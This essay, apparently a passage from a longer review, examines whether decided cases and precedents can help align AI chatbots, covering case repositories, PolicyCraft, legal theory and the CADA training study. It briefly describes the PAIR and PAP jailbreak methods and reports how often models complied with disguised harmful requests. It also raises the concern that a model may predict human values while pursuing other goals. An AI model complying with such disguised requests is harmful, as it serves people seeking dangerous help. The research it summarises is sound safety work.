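Such a test should also compare precedents with improved rules. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes two ways to make judges more consistent without precedents. One revises ambiguous rules, and the other adds instructions for interpreting them, like the conventions courts use to read statutes. Both significantly improved consistency across a panel of interpreters on 5,000 scenarios from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Precedents might still improve consistency more than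 either method.

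## Can precedents help align AI systems with human values?

A company can publish a principle for its chatbot such as "be harmless", but the chatbot still has to interpret that when a user asks how to get rid of a violent house guest. In their 2023 paper, Chen and Zhang expect such principles to have the same problems as a forum's rules, and propose supplementing them with decided cases. This would contribute to alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave in line with human values.

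Their experiments support the proposal only indirectly. In both studies, people and models applied labels such as "remove" to text that somebody else had written. Chen and Zhang did not test whether precedents improve a model's own open-ended answers or the actions of an AI agent. An answer to a medical question, for example, can go wrong in many more ways than a choice between "keep" and "remove".

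### Deciding cases before they arise

A forum builds up decisions as it moderates, but a new chatbot needs precedents before anyone uses it. Chen and Zhang therefore suggest that a community assemble a set of cases in advance and decide them by a procedure its members accept, such as deliberation followed by a vote. The community might decide whether a chatbot should give legal or medical advice, and whether the answer changes if the need is urgent or the user can't easily see a professional.

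They want the set to be comprehensive, so that a new request is likely to have a similar precedent. The cases should also be minimally ambiguous, meaning people can argue for a decision without assuming missing facts, and controversial enough that members disagree somewhat about the right decision.

Suppose people must decide whether a chatbot should tell a tenant how to withhold rent. If the case leaves out where the tenant lives or what the landlord did, two people may disagree only because they imagined different facts. Once the case includes those facts, any remaining disagreement is about how the chatbot should behave, which a vote can settle. Voting on whether the chatbot may explain what a lease is would be of little use, since nearly everyone would say yes.

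Controversial cases may make weaker precedents, though. CLG gives a case decided by 52 votes to 48 as much weight as a unanimous one, even though a different group of voters could easily have reversed the close decision. The 2023 study provides little evidence about this problem because all the disputes it used had clear verdicts. A community that records the votes behind each precedent could give close decisions less weight.

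### A repository of legal questions

Feng and colleagues began building such a collection in *Case Repositories*, with a grant from an OpenAI programme on democratic input to AI. They started with 33 requests for legal advice, many from the subreddit r/legaladvice.

In August 2023 they held six online workshops with 20 legal experts, mostly lawyers in the United States and Britain. The experts considered five ways a chatbot could respond to each question:

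- Warn that the question violates the content policy.
- Decline and recommend a professional.
- Give a general answer.
- Give a specific answer that cites relevant facts.
- Ask for more information.

The experts picked the responses they would be comfortable with a member of the public receiving, and explained which features of the case had influenced their choices. In one case, the owner of a mobile game company that sells its users' data asked what the company's legal strategy should include. The experts wanted to know where the game operated, what kind of data the company sold and whether any players were minors. The workshops produced 28 such features, which the researchers call dimensions.

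GPT-4 then rewrote questions, changing one dimension at a time. In one version of the game question, the company's advertisers collect no data. In another, they collect data separately, and in a third, they share it with the company. If people would accept a specific answer to one version but not to another, the change in the facts shows what mattered to them.

In the last step, members of the public rate each kind of response from 1 to 5 for how appropriate it is, how likely it is to harm them, and how likely it is to harm others who ask the same question. They can also edit generated cases that make no sense. Feng and colleagues report no results from this step, and the project's University of Washington website promises pilot findings but gives none. The project also leaves retrieving precedents for new questions to future work. It has produced a way to build a repository, but no evidence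 that one improves a chatbot's answers.

Sorting responses into five kinds turns an open-ended answer into a label, which makes CLG's vote possible. But the label determines only the form of the answer. A chatbot can be right to give a specific answer and still get the law wrong, and precedents about which kind of response is appropriate wouldn't reveal the mistake.

### Using cases to write rules

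The research group's later tools mostly use cases to help people write rules. With PolicyCraft (Kuo, Chen and colleagues, 2024), participants discuss and vote on concrete cases, then propose or revise policies to fit their decisions. This helps them see whether they disagree about a policy's wording or about what should happen in the case.

Students in two university courses used the system to write policies on generative AI in coursework. They reached greater consensus and their policies had more support than with a baseline system that didn't guide them in using cases. The courses adopted the policies after instructors and students refined them. This is good evidence that cases help people agree on rules. The study doesn't show whether the rules lead to better decisions, because it measured the opinions of the people who wrote them.

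Two newer systems apply similar ideas to AI behaviour. *Botender* (Kuo, Seering and colleagues, 2025) generates scenarios that prompt a community to discuss how its bot should act. Members use the scenarios to revise the bot and decide together whether to deploy the changes. *PolicyPad* (Feng, Cheong and colleagues, 2025) lets policy designers draft rules for a language model together while privately testing how it behaves under them. Both systems use cases to find faults in the instructions, not as precedents.

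The two uses are compatible. Chen and Zhang suggest that a community could look for patterns in its most-cited precedents and summarise them as rules for newcomers.

### What legal theory adds

Legal scholars have long debated how far judges should rely on principles and how far on past cases. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), Nicholas Caputo applies that debate to AI. Caputo compares case-based alignment with the work of Cass Sunstein, who sees legal reasoning largely as analogy between cases. In Constitutional AI, the company Anthropic has a model rank possible answers according to written principles and uses the rankings to train a chatbot. Caputo likens this method to Ronald Dworkin's view that judges must interpret the law in light of moral principles.

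Caputo borrows Sunstein's idea of an incompletely theorized agreement, in which people agree on an outcome but not on the reason for it. One parent may want stricter protections for children online because of privacy, and another because of addictive design, but they can still decide many cases the same way. A repository can record those decisions without settling the underlying dispute, which is useful for a chatbot that serves people with different values.

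This partly justifies CLG's practice of recording outcomes without reasons, since asking for reasons might have prevented the agreement. But the precedents help little when those reasons support different decisions. If a new feature would limit children's screen time by collecting more of their data, the two parents will probably disagree, and their earlier agreements won't show why.

Principles have a different weakness, which is that they can be vague. Caputo discusses an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers trained a model on little more than the principle of doing what is good for humanity. It detected harmful answers better than a model trained on human feedback, but the researchers acknowledged that the principle left the model to decide what "good for humanity" meant. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 is meant to reduce such vagueness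 by giving reasons for its principles. It relies on the model's judgment in most situations, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. CLG's precedents lack such reasons, but they would show how people want the principles applied in particular hard cases.

Caputo recommends using both principles and cases. The public would choose the principles, a language model would generate cases where they are hard to apply, and people would judge each case and explain their decisions. When Caputo wrote the article, the Washington team had not yet used its cases to train a model. Caputo has since begun working with the team, so the account is sympathetic as well as critical.

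### Training a model on rules and cases

In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) train models with cases. They start from deliberative alignment, OpenAI's method of training a model to reason about detailed safety rules before it answers, but they worry that such rules are too rigid. For example, a model told to refuse all requests for cyberattacks would turn away an instructor whose students need to attack a simple practice website the instructor runs.

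They first compared two kinds of prompt without any training. One contained detailed safety rules, and the other combined a short instruction to respect social norms and the law with illustrative cases. They measured how often three open models complied with harmful requests, including requests disguised by two attack methods: PAIR, which uses another model to keep rewriting a request until it succeeds, and PAP, which relies on persuasion.

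Under both attacks, all three models complied with fewer requests when given cases than when given detailed rules. However, both cases and rules made LLaMA-3-8B more vulnerable to the PAIR attack. It complied with 44.4% of the PAIR requests with no safety prompt, 72.2% with cases and 78.3% with rules. Both helped Deepthought-8B, a model built to reason before answering, whose rate fell from 84.0% without a prompt to 55.8% with rules and 48.4% with cases.

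Jin and colleagues then developed a training method called CADA, which uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). The model receives a harmful request together with the short instruction and relevant cases, and writes out its reasoning and a final answer. Its reward, *r*, is −1 if it complies, 0 if it refuses without giving any reasoning, and 1 if it refuses with reasoning. Training then maximises the average of

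(*r* − average recent reward) − 0.01 × KL

Here KL measures how far the model's answers have moved from the original model's. The penalty is there to stop the model from learning to refuse everything.

Jin and colleagues used 500 harmful requests for training and compared CADA with the original models and with two other ways of training on cases. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate reasoning written with the help of the cases. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), it learns to prefer that reasoning to a bare refusal. The table shows how often each version complied with 313 disguised harmful requests (lower is better) and how often it answered 250 harmless requests that might sound alarming, such as how to "eliminate jobs" at a company.

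| Model | Training | Complied under PAIR | Complied under PAP | Answered harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | None added | 44.4% | 19.4% | 88.0% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Supervised, with cases | 30.5% | 12.2% | 85.2% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | DPO, with cases | 37.8% | 13.7% | 88.8% |
| LLaMA-3-8B | CADA | 20.4% | 8.1% | 89.1% |
| Deepthought-8B | None added | 84.0% | 48.7% | 88.8% |
| Deepthought-8B | Supervised, with cases | 78.6% | 31.1% | 86.6% |
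| Deepthought-8B | DPO, with cases | 81.1% | 35.1% | 90.8% |
| Deepthought-8B | CADA | 76.2% | 23.0% | 91.2% |

CADA did best in every column for both models, and scores on tests of mathematics, reasoning and general knowledge barely changed. The gains on harmless requests were small, with LLaMA answering about three more out of 250 and Deepthought about six more. Deepthought still complied with about three quarters of the PAIR requests.

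All the trained versions in the table used cases, so their results show which training method worked best but don't compare cases with rules. Jin and colleagues made that comparison separately, using supervised fine-tuning. LLaMA complied with 38.0% of the PAIR requests after training on detailed rules and 30.5% after training on cases. For Deepthought, the figures were 79.9% and 78.6%, respectively.

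Even this doesn't isolate the effect of cases, because the versions with cases also had much shorter rules. A version with the short rules and no cases would have shown how much the cases added. Some of the improvement may come from giving small models less text, much as GPT-4 Turbo seemed to struggle with the 27 rules of r/Games.

The reward also bears little resemblance to legal reasoning. Every training request is harmful, so refusing is always correct, and any written reasoning gets full credit regardless of its quality. The model therefore can't learn from this reward how to distinguish the cybersecurity instructor from a criminal.

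Training on cases also loses some of CLG's advantages. With retrieval, a user can see which precedents led to a decision, and a community can delete a bad precedent and change future decisions at once. After training, the cases' influence is spread through the model's parameters, so nobody can look up the precedent behind an answer, and removing its influence would probably take more training. The advantage of training is that the model doesn't have to search for cases and read them each time it answers. The cases in CADA also come from researchers or from the model itself, so even if they make a model safer, they don't carry the authority of a community's decision.

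### Whose decisions, and for how long?

A community's past decisions may be biased, and its values may change. In the intermediate draft, Chen and Zhang propose retiring precedents that decision-makers now rarely cite and overturning those that decision-makers flag as wrong. If the system also records which precedents each decision relied on, overturning a precedent can trigger a review of the decisions that relied on it.

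Such a review could be important because a mistaken decision can become a precedent for later ones, which makes the mistake look well established. But rare citation is a poor sign that a precedent is out of date. A case about an unusual emergency may go uncited for years and still be the right guide in the next emergency. Flags also won't reveal a bias that most decision-makers share, so affected users would also need a way to challenge precedents.

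Caputo's main criticism, following Sunstein, is that any two cases are alike in countless ways and different in countless others, so somebody has to decide which similarities and differences matter. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the example of a father who takes off his hat in church and tells his son to do the same. The boy can't tell from this alone whether it matters which hand he uses or how quickly he does it.

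In *Case Repositories*, experts choose the relevant features. Caputo objects that this excludes other people's views, and wants the public to deliberate about similarity too. That would make the choice more democratic, but many people wouldn't know that privacy law varies from state to state, so they might overlook the user's location. It seems better for experts to suggest features and for the public to add to them or reject them.

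Chen and Zhang also warn that their results may not carry over to marginalised groups or more sensitive topics. Precedents did help with the ratings of people who had been targets of toxic posts, but that group could draw on its own past ratings. For a small group that makes up only a few per cent of the voters in a shared repository, the precedents could repeatedly reflect the majority's view of the group. Separate repositories might help, but a general-purpose chatbot would then have to know which one to use for each user.

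Cases also reveal little about a community's general values, as Chen and Zhang concede. A list of removed comments doesn't show what a forum is for. Written rules can also express ideals that a community doesn't yet live up to, and Chen and Zhang think this may be one reason decisions and guidelines diverge. An AI system that learned only from precedents could copy the community's failures to meet those ideals. This is a strong argument for the combination they favour, in which rules state the values and precedents show how to apply them. The rules can also be grounds for overturning a precedent.

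### Knowing values and acting on them

A more basic objection to any plan to teach AI systems human values through law is that a system can learn what people value without adopting those values. Just as a fraudster may know exactly what the law forbids, a capable model may be able to predict a community's decisions perfectly while pursuing some other goal. Better precedents would improve the model's predictions without changing its goals.

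Defenders of learning from law reply that working out what people want is also hard, since a developer who could give a model any goal would still need to specify a good one. This is a fair reply, but it means that precedents are at best a partial solution, and the part of the problem they address may get easier as models become better at understanding people.

Precedents could also help without changing a model's goals, because a separate system could use CLG to check a chatbot's answers before users see them. The check would cover only what the second system is shown, and that system would have to mark the precedents honestly, though people could inspect its marks.

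Training aims to change the model's behaviour directly, but results from Jin and colleagues show that the change can be incomplete. After CADA, Deepthought complied with 0.2% of harmful requests when they were stated plainly and 76.2% when they were disguised using PAIR. It may have failed to recognise the disguised requests as harmful, so this doesn't prove that it didn't care about harm. But its responses to plain requests were a poor guide to how it would respond when someone was trying to mislead it.
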